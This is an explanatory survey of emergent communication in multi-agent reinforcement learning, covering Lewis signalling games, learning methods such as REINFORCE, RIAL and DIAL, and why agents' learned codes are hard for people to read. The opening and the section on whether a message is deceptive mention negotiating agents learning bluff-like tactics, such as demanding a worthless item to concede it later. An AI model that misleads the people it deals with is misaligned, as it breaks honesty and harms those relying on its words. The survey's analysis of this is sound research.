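# Emergent communication and bargaining tactics in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how they are interpreted

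## Agents, rewards and messages

Emergent communication occurs when artificial agents develop a system of signals during training that nobody designed. Programmers give the agents a task and a communication channel, and reward them for results. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, stress that the symbols start with no meaning or rules of use and acquire both as the agents interact. *Emergent Language* (2024), a review of 181 publications by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, found that interest in the subject began with the origins of human language and has since moved towards how such signals can be useful to machines. When the agents' interests conflict, the same kind of training can also produce bargaining moves that look like bluffing. For example, an agent may ask for an item that is worthless to it, then give it up as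 if it were a concession.

### Learning from reward

In this literature, an agent is a program that makes observations, takes actions and receives rewards, which are numbers. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of an agent that can step left or right in a corridor of three cells. A step succeeds four times in five and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Only entering the right-hand cell earns a reward, which is 1, and each step of delay cuts the value of a later reward by a tenth. The best policy is always to step right, which is worth about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the left-hand one. The reward is defined by the outcome rather than by the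 steps that lead to it, and training finds behaviour that earns it. Messages arise in the same way, so their form can surprise the people who set the task.

Agents often see only part of what matters, a condition known as partial observation. Communication is useful when one agent can see what another needs to know. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor identifies the correct room 85% of the time. After one reading of "left", the agent should put the probability of the left room at 0.85, and after a second "left", at about 0.97. It can keep taking readings, or a second agent with a clear view of the object could tell it the right room with one signal.

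Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define multi-agent reinforcement learning as the search for good policies for two or more agents in a shared environment. Each agent can treat the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that this simplification holds exactly while the others' policies stay fixed and fails while they are also learning, because the environment then changes as they learn. Designers often supply the other agents through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. This is convenient, but agents that develop a code in self-play have only had to use it with partners that share their training history.

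### Interests and cheap talk

How much agents can gain from talking depends on how closely their rewards agree. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis adopted the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a spectrum of games. The spectrum runs from games in which the players' payoffs are equal in every outcome to games in which they sum to zero, and most situations fall somewhere in between.

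The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives an example in which two people want to meet for dinner and must each choose between Luigi's and Fabio's. If both get 1 for meeting at either place and 0 for missing each other, their interests are shared. If one gets 2 at Luigi's and 1 at Fabio's, and the other the reverse, their interests are mixed, because both would still rather meet than not but they disagree about where. If one is instead a debt collector and the other the debtor, so that whatever one gains the other loses, their interests are opposed. Reinforcement learning researchers call these common-payoff, general-sum and zero-sum games, respectively.

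"I am going to Luigi's" is useful news to a friend, but a debt collector has no reason to believe it from a debtor who is avoiding him. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, messages that don't directly affect payoffs carry no information in any equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player could do better by changing its own policy alone.) In bargaining, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. When the players are artificial agents, the programmer can choose how much they conflict. For example, making two bargainers prosocial, meaning that each receives the sum of both gains as its reward, removes the conflict between them without changing the goods they are dividing.

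It also matters whether a message commits its sender to anything. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, used "cheap talk" for communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Garrido-Merchán describes its neural network form as a second output that feeds into the other agents' observations but does not enter any reward term. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a negotiation game, built by Cao and colleagues in 2018, in which an agent sends a cheap-talk message and proposes a division of the goods at each turn. The proposal becomes binding if the partner accepts it, but the message never binds anyone. An agent may therefore be held to a bad proposal, while a misleading message hurts its sender only if the partner reacts badly.

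Talk can still convey information when it affects payoffs only through the listener's response. In an example from Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996), a company, Rayco, must give Sally either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco does not. If she is happier in the job that suits her ability, and Rayco also does better with her in it, she has no reason to lie and Rayco has good reason to believe her. If Sally instead wants the demanding job whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from her claim that it is high.

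Economists often reserve "signalling" for messages that take money or effort to send, such as a course of education that an able worker finds easier to complete, but papers on emergent communication use "signalling game" for Lewis's model, in which sending a signal takes neither.

### Lewis's signalling game

The Philosophers' Magazine sets the game in Boston. Robert Newman, sexton of the Old North Church, can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea, but the colonists cannot. The two routes are equally likely. Suppose he can hang out one lantern or two, nobody has agreed what either signal means, and the colonists can guard the road or the shore. If they guard the right place, Newman and the colonists each get a reward of 1; otherwise, they each get 0.

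The sexton's policy has to name a signal for each state, so he has four policies to choose from if he does not randomise. The colonists' policy has to name an action for each signal, which gives four more. The average payoffs, the same for both sides, are these:

| Sexton's policy | One: road; two: shore | One: shore; two: road | Always road | Always shore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land: one; sea: two | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
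| Land: two; sea: one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two combinations earn a reward of 1, and Lewis called them signalling systems. They give the signals opposite meanings, so one lantern means land in the first and sea in the second. Each is stable because if either side alone changes its policy, its reward drops to 0.5 or 0.

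The four cells at the bottom right are also stable. The sexton gains nothing by matching the lanterns to the route if the colonists always guard the road, and they gain nothing by watching for a signal if he hangs the same number of lanterns every night. This is babbling, which the glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as an equilibrium where the sender's strategy does not depend on what it knows and the receiver's does not depend on the signal. The remaining cells with a payoff of 0.5 are not stable. If the colonists already read one lantern as land and two as sea, a sexton who always hangs one can double the payoff by hanging two when the attack comes by sea.

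Neither code has an advantage in the game. Skyrms (2008) explains in *Signals* that swapping the two signals in both the sender's and the receiver's policies leaves every payoff unchanged. Philosophers since antiquity had worried that this symmetry left no sufficient reason for one code to arise rather than the other. Skyrms answers that learning or evolution breaks the symmetry, and chance determines which code results. Garrido-Merchán observes that, for artificial agents, two independent training runs will therefore generally produce incompatible codes. If each run is equally likely to end in either signalling system, a sender from one run paired with a receiver from the other scores 1 half the time and 0 half the time. Their average score is 0.5, the same as if they ignored signals altogether.

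Babbling, where messages carry no information, is a more serious risk for machines than for people. Farrell and Rabin grant that it is always an equilibrium, but they call it absurd when Sally and Rayco share a language and have no reason to mislead each other, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether to believe them. They add that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided Rayco understood. Agents that start from random network weights have no usual meanings to rely on, so all their messages are arbitrary in this way. Garrido-Merchán accordingly argues that a run which ends with a useless channel has converged to the wrong equilibrium, and that a better optimiser would not fix it.

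Larger games have features that the two-by-two case does not show. With three states, three actions and only two signals, the best possible success rate is two in three. With two states and three signals, Skyrms's simulated learners always reach efficient signalling, often using two of the signals as synonyms. He also considers a game with three states and two actions, where one action is right for the first state, the other is right for the third, and both earn some reward in the second. An efficient code groups the second state with whichever of the other two requires the action that earns more reward in the second. The code therefore groups states by what the receiver should do, and these groups can differ from the categories a human observer would find natural.

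In Lewis's account, which was about people, a convention holds because everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if they do. A network that learns from reward needs no such expectations, and Skyrms counts it a virtue of the game that one can define a signalling system without first giving the players a mental language. It is less clear whether the result is a convention in Lewis's full sense. Tyler Burge objected in 1975, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that even human parties to a convention need not know that any alternative exists, because its arbitrariness depends on the situation rather than on what they believe. His objection removes one obstacle to calling a code learned by machines conventional, but reward training by itself does not supply the expectations that Lewis also requires.

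The game began in philosophy with Lewis, and researchers later studied it in hand-built simulations and then with deep learning. Early simulations used populations of simple agents that developed shared vocabularies. In the naming game, associated with Luc Steels, pairs of agents invent and copy names for objects until the population settles on one name for each. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) describes the wider family of "language games", to which the naming game belongs, as games in which a population builds a signalling system through repeated pairwise coordination. In 1998 John Batali had one small network encode simple phrases as strings of characters for another to decode, and the strings came to mirror the grammar of the phrases. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) traces two further lines of research, Skyrms's work on evolution and learning and the "iterated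 learning" experiments, in which each generation learns its code from the one before. Peters and colleagues date the upsurge of work with multi-agent reinforcement learning to 2016–2018. In 2016 Foerster and colleagues trained deep networks to develop protocols for coordination. A year later Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had a sender look at two photographs, one marked as the target, and emit a single symbol that a receiver used to identify the target. Versions of that task remain standard. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses one in which the sender emits a sequence of integers and the receiver must find the sender's input among several distractors.

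### Three questions about a message

Discussions of these experiments often run together whether a message is used, what it means and whether it is deceptive.

For agents to use a communication channel, the sender's messages have to depend on what it observes or is about to do (positive signalling), and the receiver has to behave differently because of them (positive listening). The lantern table shows that signalling can occur without listening. A sexton who faithfully distinguishes land from sea sends a fully informative signal, but it changes nothing if the colonists always guard the road. A good score also doesn't prove that the agents communicated through the symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni cite agents that passed information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, whatever the messages contained.

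A signal's meaning can be unclear even when its use is certain. One lantern might mean "they are coming by land" or "guard the road", and in a game with one right action per state, observing play cannot show which. Skyrms therefore measures two kinds of information in a signal, about the state and about the coming act. Both are at their maximum in the signalling systems, but also in the two cells of the table with a payoff of 0, where the colonists always draw the wrong conclusion. The quantity of information therefore does not fully determine whether communication succeeds. *Successful Misunderstandings* gave senders and receivers the same reward but placed them in separate environments with very few common observations. It recorded coordination and agreement about the signals as separate results, and found that the agents learned to coordinate without being understood.

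Deception depends on whether the agents share a convention and whether their interests diverge. Lewis remarks that a man lying in Welsh is still using Welsh, though he violates its convention. If lanterns have no conventional meaning, a sexton cannot lie by hanging one. If they do, a false signal can benefit him only when his interests differ from those of the person he is signalling. When their interests are shared, hanging the wrong lantern hurts him as much as anyone, so a mistake is the likelier explanation.

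The transcript of a negotiation isn't enough to establish that an agent lied. Suppose an agent asks for hats it has no use for and later trades them for books. Read as English, the request looks like a lie. That judgment would change if the partner had never adjusted an offer in response to such requests, or if requests in that protocol had come to mark an opening position and carried no information about what the hats are worth.

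## How reward alone produces a shared code

The sexton and the colonists can arrive at a code without planning one, as long as each side tends to repeat what has worked. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes the standard model, in which each side draws balls from urns. The sexton has one urn for land and one for sea, each starting with one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". The colonists have an urn for each signal, each starting with one "road" ball and one "shore" ball. Each side draws at random from the urn that matches what it sees, acts on the ball and puts it back. If the colonists guard the right place, each side adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn, and otherwise the urns stay as they were.

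### From an accident to a convention

Both sides always earn their reward together, so Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, use a single set of weights for the two of them. The weight for "land, one" is the number of "one lantern" balls in the sexton's land urn, and also the number of "road" balls in the colonists' one-lantern urn. When the sexton sees a land attack, the probability that he hangs one lantern is the weight for "land, one" divided by the total weight for land. When the colonists see one lantern, the probability that they guard the road is the same weight divided by the total weight for one lantern. Four rounds might go like this:

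| Round | Attack | Lanterns | Guarded | Land, one | Land, two | Sea, one | Sea, two | Chance of success next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Land | One | Road | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Sea | One | Road | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 3 | Sea | Two | Shore | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | Land | One | Road | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.59 |

In round 1 the colonists guard the road by luck. Afterwards the sexton hangs one lantern for a land attack two times in three, and the colonists respond to one lantern by guarding the road two times in three, so the same success becomes more likely. Their chance of success against a sea attack temporarily falls from 0.5 to 0.42, because one lantern now inclines them towards the road. The success in round 3 starts to build the other half of the code. If the sexton had happened to hang two lanterns in round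 1 and the colonists had still guessed the road, the weights would have begun to favour the opposite code.

According to *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that this process ends in a signalling system with probability 1 when the two states are equally likely. The learners begin by signalling at random, and chance variations are enough to move them away from this.

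Hu and colleagues proved that in larger games the expected reward still rises on average, but learning can settle permanently on an imperfect code. Suppose the British could also come by river and the sexton had a third lantern. He might hang either one or two lanterns for land, and three for both sea and river. The colonists would then stop every land attack but only half of those by sea or river, succeeding two times in three. Hanging two lanterns for the river wouldn't help, because the colonists would still guard the road.

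### Learning from reward alone with neural networks

An urn model needs a separate count for every pairing of state and signal, which is impractical when the sender sees photographs. A neural network instead computes the probability of each message from what the sender observes, using numbers called parameters that are adjusted during training. The main training methods differ in how much information the sender receives about a message's effect.

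REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, is the closest to the urns. The sender observes a state s and picks a message m at random according to its current probabilities. The receiver acts, and the training program then adjusts the sender's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log p(m | s)

Here p(m | s) is the probability the sender gave the message it sent, and ∇ log p(m | s) is the direction of change in the parameters that makes this message more likely. The step size α is small, r is the reward, and b is a baseline. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a software toolkit for these experiments, uses a running average of the reward as the baseline to make the updates less noisy. If the average reward so far is 0.5, a success gives r − b = 0.5 and makes the message more likely. A failure gives −0.5 and makes it less likely, whereas failures in the urn model have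 no effect.

The sender's only feedback is the reward, a single number that doesn't show whether the sender or the receiver caused a failure. A sender gets the same 0 for a right message that the receiver misreads as for a wrong message. The problem grows with the length of the message. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) allowed up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, which gives about 10⁵⁶ possible messages, and a sender can try only a tiny fraction of them.

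*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced another method that relies only on reward, called reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL). Each agent's network estimates how much reward will follow each action and each message it could choose. These estimates are called Q-values. In the basic version, independent Q-learning, each agent learns its own estimates. An agent usually picks the message with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it picks at random. Training then moves the estimate for the chosen message towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for the next step.

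Deep Q-learning normally retrains on a store of past experience. Foerster and colleagues turned this off because a record of how a partner responded to a message becomes misleading once the partner has changed.

### Passing the receiver's error back to the sender

Foerster and colleagues' second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), gives the sender much more information. During training, the sender's message is a real number that feeds directly into the receiver's network. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each part of a network contributed to an error, runs from the receiver's error back through the channel into the sender. The sender's update therefore reflects how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error. After training, messages above zero become 1 and all others become 0, so the agents exchange single bits.

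This rounding does little harm if the messages are already far from zero. To push them there, Foerster and colleagues added random noise to the channel during training. Noise blurs values in the middle of the range more than values at the ends, so the messages gathered at the two extremes.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a small game to explain DIAL's advantage over RIAL. Two agents each see a private number, 0 or 1. One sends a single bit, and the other chooses between two numbered actions. The reward is 1 or −1, depending on whether the sum of the two numbers and the action is even or odd. Before the agents have a code, each action earns 1 half the time and −1 half the time. The average reward is therefore 0 whichever bit the sender chooses, so a RIAL sender has nothing to learn from on average. In DIAL, the learning signal that reaches the sender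 also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the good and bad outcomes do not cancel out.

Agents trained with DIAL are not separate learners. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that a continuous channel gives each agent access to the other's internal states and turns the system into one large network. DIAL's success is therefore good evidence that a useful protocol exists and that training can find it, but weaker evidence that independent agents would reach one from reward alone.

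The Gumbel-softmax relaxation does a similar job for a vocabulary of symbols. Choosing one symbol from a list is a jump from one option to another, and backpropagation cannot pass through a jump. During training the sender therefore emits a blend of all the symbols, in which symbol i has the weight

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

where pᵢ is the sender's probability for symbol i, gᵢ is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each symbol gets the largest weight exactly as often as its probability requires. Suppose two symbols have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the noise happens to be 0.1 and 0.5. At a temperature of 1 the weights are 0.61 and 0.39. At 0.1 they are 0.99 and 0.01, which is almost a single symbol.

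A blend can carry much more information than a symbol, and agents may come to depend on that extra information. Havrylov and Titov found that success fell by up to 20% when agents trained on blends had to use real symbols in testing. The researchers preferred a "straight-through" version, which sends only the symbol with the largest weight and uses the blend just to calculate the update. The resulting updates are slightly wrong, but after the first 400 updates they almost always pointed in broadly the right direction.

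In Havrylov and Titov's game, the receiver had to find the sender's photograph among 128. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates as the straight-through method and generally led to less successful protocols. It did better only when messages were limited to one symbol. Havrylov and Titov suggest that noisy updates matter less in this easier case, so REINFORCE benefits from updates that are correct on average.

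Work aimed at performance has largely followed DIAL. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (Zhang, Zhong and Yu, 2026) traces a line from RIAL and DIAL to later systems that average the agents' messages, learn when an agent should send a message, or learn which agents should receive it. The paper's framework trains all the agents together, with updates passing through the channel, and then runs them independently.

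### The prisoners and the switch

Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL and DIAL on a well-known riddle. A warden keeps 100 prisoners in separate cells. Every day he picks one at random, possibly someone he has picked before, and takes him to a room with only a light bulb and its switch. The prisoner can see the switch and may flip it. He may also announce that all the prisoners have now visited the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot talk afterwards.

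One solution is to appoint a counter. Each of the other prisoners turns the switch on once, at the first opportunity, and only the counter turns it off. When he has turned it off 99 times, he makes the announcement.

The artificial agents can't agree on a plan beforehand, so they have to find one through training. Foerster and colleagues used three prisoners with a six-day limit and four prisoners with a ten-day limit. A correct announcement earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and no announcement earned 0. With three prisoners, everyone visits the room within six days in only 74% of episodes, so no policy can average more than 0.74. Always announcing on the last day without looking at the switch would average 0.48.

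The protocol that emerged for three prisoners uses the switch to record how many of them have visited. From the third day on, a visitor knows that either one or two prisoners have been in the room before him, because a third would have ended the game. One switch is enough to distinguish these two cases. An earlier paper by the same group, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), applied a related method to the riddle, and there "on" came to mean two visitors and "off" one.

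Suppose Ann enters on the first day and Ben on the second. Ben knows that someone else has already visited, so he sets the switch to on. If Ann returns on the third day, she doesn't touch it. When Cal enters for the first time on the fourth day and finds the switch on, he knows that he is the third visitor and makes the announcement. If Ann had visited on both of the first two days, she would have left the switch off, and the next newcomer would have turned it on. Each prisoner has to keep track of the day and of whether he has already visited.

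With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, whether the agents had separate networks or shared one. DIAL with a shared network was the fastest. The task was much harder with four prisoners, and each agent then had 4 to the power of 88,572 possible policies by Foerster and colleagues' formula. DIAL with a shared network again did best, but RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. Sharing a network makes it easier for agents to agree on a code, because the same parameters determine how an agent sets and reads the switch.

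The experiments with the related method also suggest that communication began after about 3,500 episodes, when agents with a working switch began to outperform agents with a disabled one. With four prisoners, the agents typically used the switch to distinguish two previous visitors from three, and made a false announcement about 5% of the time.

### Why learning often fails

Babbling can persist because neither side gains from using the channel until the other does. In the lantern game, the agents escape babbling because any slight regularity in one side's behavior gives the other something to learn from. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that agents may not escape it when one action is clearly best without communication.

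Suppose the British come by land four times in five. Colonists who ignore the lanterns and always guard the road succeed 80% of the time. If the sexton's signals are right 70% of the time, they carry information, but colonists who follow them succeed only that often. The colonists therefore learn to ignore the lanterns. The sexton's signals then have no effect on the reward, so he has no incentive to become more accurate. A common training technique rewards agents for behaving randomly so that they keep exploring, but it makes this problem worse by pushing the sender's messages towards noise.

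Eccles and colleagues' solution was to add a term to each agent's training objective. The sender's term encourages positive signalling, based on the mutual information between its message m and its experience x:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The value is high when the sender uses all its symbols about equally often overall but its choice is predictable in each situation. Maximising the value directly led to poor solutions, so the training objective instead targeted a moderate level of predictability in each situation.

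The listener's term encourages positive listening. It rewards a large difference between the listener's action probabilities and an estimate of what they would be without the messages. Neither term assigns a meaning to any symbol, and most ways of reacting to messages are useless or harmful. The terms are meant to get the agents using the channel at all, so that the ordinary reward can then shape the code.

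They tried this on two tasks. In the first, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener sees another digit and has to give the sum. In Treasure Hunt, one agent can find the treasure at the end of one of four tunnels but cannot reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search. The finder sends one of five symbols at each step. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the agents clearly beat what they could achieve without communication:

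| Added bias | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The order of events in the digit task supports the explanation. When the listener had the extra term, the speaker's potential gain from the channel rose first, and the listener's followed. When the speaker had the term, the order was reversed. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener produced no successful runs, probably because a speaker can influence a listener with messages unrelated to what the speaker sees.

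The added terms do not guarantee a good code. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, so the other agent still had to search the remaining three when it was not.

### Separate learners in 2025

Two experiments from 2025 tested agents with separate networks and no special help with communication, with very different results. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) placed two agents on a five-by-five grid, where each could see only the cells next to it. The grid held two items with different scores, and each agent could see the score of only one of them. To succeed, both agents had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment, within ten steps. They could not see each other, but each could send one of four symbols at every step. Success earned a reward of 1 plus a bonus for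 speed, and failure earned −1.

Two agents trained together succeeded in 98.7% of test episodes, which used scores that had not appeared in training. When the experimenters paired an agent with a copy of itself, success dropped to 6.5%. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's signals but not its own, so the original pair used a different code in each direction, and the reward did not favor using the same code for both.

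Two changes to the training fixed this:

| Training | Success with another agent | Success with a copy of itself | Similarity of the agents' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, always with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents, sometimes with themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
| Three agents, always with one another | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

An agent with two partners does better if both can understand the same signals, which favours a common code. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each with its two neighbours and with itself. Agents that had never trained together could still cooperate, but the farther apart they were around the ring, the less successful they were and the less similar their messages.

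In a harder test where both items had high scores, so neither agent could guess the answer from its own item, agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time. Agents trained without messages succeeded 40% of the time, or 60% if they could see each other move.

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compared a learned code with a partly engineered one. Two agents had to reach two different goals on a grid, and each could see only nearby cells. In the learned version, each agent sent one bit per step, and reward alone determined its meaning. In the engineered version, each agent used a learned model to simulate its next three steps, and a second network compressed this plan into a message of eight symbols. Training still determined what the symbols meant, but the designers had chosen plans as the subject of the messages.

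| Grid | No communication | Learned messages | Plan-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The comparison is uneven, because eight symbols from a vocabulary of eight can carry 24 bits and the learned message carried one. But when Hill and colleagues tried larger learned channels, almost none reached a 1% success rate, which they attribute to the agents having more possibilities to explore.

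It is also doubtful that the learned messages explain the lead over silent agents. On a smaller grid with limited vision, replacing every message with a constant reduced success only from 31.9% to 30.3%, so most of what those agents had learned evidently did not depend on their partners' messages.

Hill and colleagues also built a version in which each agent could see only its partner's goal, so the agents could not succeed without communicating, but they still failed to learn a code. Hill and colleagues conclude that complex coordination needs engineered structure. However, the foraging agents started with no code and no such structure, and they solved a task in which each held information the other needed. Hill and colleagues had limited computing power and found their learned version very sensitive to settings such as network size, so their failures may be due as much to the training as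 to the method.

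## Why the codes are hard for people to read

Agents in these experiments are rewarded for succeeding at a task, whether or not people can understand their messages. The codes they learn are hard to read for several reasons. The symbols are arbitrary, so their form gives no clue to their meaning. A message may stand for a whole situation, with no part that means anything alone. It may refer to features of the input that people do not notice. Different pairs of agents may use different codes, and one agent may use different codes in different roles. All of this can happen without any aim to conceal information, so an unreadable message is not in itself a sign of secrecy.

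### Two codes that earn the same reward

Suppose a sender sees one of 16 objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. It sends two letters, each of them A, B, C or D, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver names the right object. The first letter of this code gives the colour and the second gives the shape:

| Compositional code | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
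| Red | AA | AB | AC | AD |
| Blue | BA | BB | BC | BD |
| Green | CA | CB | CC | CD |
| Yellow | DA | DB | DC | DD |

Another code uses the same 16 messages in a different arrangement:

| Scrambled code | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | DD | CB | BC | AA |
| Blue | BB | AD | DA | CC |
| Green | CA | DC | AB | BD |
| Yellow | AC | BA | CD | DB |

Every object still has its own message, so agents that have learned the scrambled code also earn 1 every time. But only the first code is compositional, which means that a message's meaning is built from the meanings of its parts. A person who knew that each letter stood for one attribute could work out the whole code from five well-chosen examples. In the scrambled code, a first letter of D occurs once with each colour and once with each shape, as does every other letter in either position, so a single letter carries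 no information about colour or shape. To learn this code, the person would need 15 examples and could get the last message by elimination.

There are about 21 trillion ways to assign the 16 messages to the 16 objects. Only 1,152 of them, or about one in 18 billion, use one position for colour and the other for shape. The reward does not favour these codes, though the ratio is not the probability that agents will learn one, because training does not pick codes at random.

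The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, which is the correlation, across every pair of objects, between how much the objects differ and how much their messages differ. The compositional code scores 1, and randomly shuffled codes score 0 on average. The scrambled code scores −0.67 because objects that share a colour or a shape always have messages that differ in both letters.

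### Messages that stand for whole objects

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, showed how the limits on a channel affect the kind of code agents learn. They used 64 objects that varied in colour, shape and style, with four possible values for each. An answerer agent saw the object, and a questioner agent had to report two of its attributes. Only the questioner knew which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the rest.

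| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right, familiar objects | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | Erased between rounds | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols each, the agents in effect used a lookup table. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols to identify the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a red, filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1.

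The agents had three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, exactly enough for one per attribute and one per value, but they did not use them that way. The questioner's first symbol indicated which two attributes it wanted, and its second added no information. The answerer used its two symbols together to identify one of the 16 possible answers, so the second had no meaning without the first.

Individual symbols took on stable meanings only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory of the previous round. In that setup, the questioner used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. The reply 1 meant blue after X and triangle after Y, so a person would still need to see the question to understand the answer.

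The result is suggestive, but the last step changed the vocabulary and the memory together, and the test used only about 13 new objects. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues ran a much larger series of experiments in which the receiver had to reconstruct all the attributes of the sender's input. They withheld 10% of the combinations for testing. With two attributes of ten values each, the agents failed on every new combination. With 100 values each, they got 92.7% right in one setting. This improvement was not due only to having more training examples. When the researchers drew the same number of examples from 200 values per attribute, so that the agents saw each value with a smaller share of its possible partners, accuracy fell to 22.8%. Having only 64 objects may therefore explain much of why Kottur and colleagues' scores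 were low.

The codes that worked for new combinations were often not compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues compared success on new combinations with three measures of compositionality in 141 settings, and found a significant correlation with any of the measures in only four settings. In one setting, the topographic similarity of codes that succeeded on more than 98% of new combinations ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

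To see how such codes worked, the researchers took one with three symbols per message and shuffled the symbols in some positions but not others. The receiver identified the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but adding it to either of the others resolved the ambiguous cases and raised accuracy on the corresponding attribute to 100%. In a second code, which handled new combinations equally well, no single position let the receiver recover either attribute more than 8% of the time. A person could partly decode the first code symbol by symbol, but could decode almost none of the second that way.

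In these experiments, 90% of the codes in which each position mostly tracked one attribute achieved more than 80% accuracy on new combinations. This compositional structure was therefore nearly sufficient for generalisation, but codes without it could also generalise.

In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) found that non-compositional codes could do as well as compositional ones, or better, depending on the task. By contrast, in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) found settings in which agents needed a compositional code to handle new combinations, although having one did not guarantee success. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, a review of about ten years of research, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) suggest that part of the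 problem is how compositionality is measured. Topographic similarity is lower for codes with synonyms and free word order, which human languages also have, so a low score can mean that a code has structure the measure misses.

### Signals about features people do not notice

A code can be unreadable even when each message is a single symbol. In *How agents see things* (2018), Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the 2017 game in which a sender uses one symbol to show a receiver which of two photographs is the target. They used 463 kinds of object and 100 symbols. An image-recognition network turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the agents received in place of the image. In the final test, the researchers replaced these lists with random numbers. Agents that had learned symbols for "dog" or "car" should then have had to guess, which succeeds half the time.

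| Training | Test: same photographs for both agents | Test: different photographs of the same kinds of object | Test: random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs for both agents | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs of the same kinds of object | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The original experimenters introduced the version with different photographs to encourage agents to form general concepts, because agents looking at different dogs cannot rely on the details of one picture. Yet agents trained on that version did slightly better with noise than with new photographs of the type they had trained on.

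The symbols apparently encoded a comparison between the two images. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that agents could solve the original game by comparing the average brightness of patches of the two pictures, perhaps with only two symbols. A person trying to read such a code would find no symbol for "dog".

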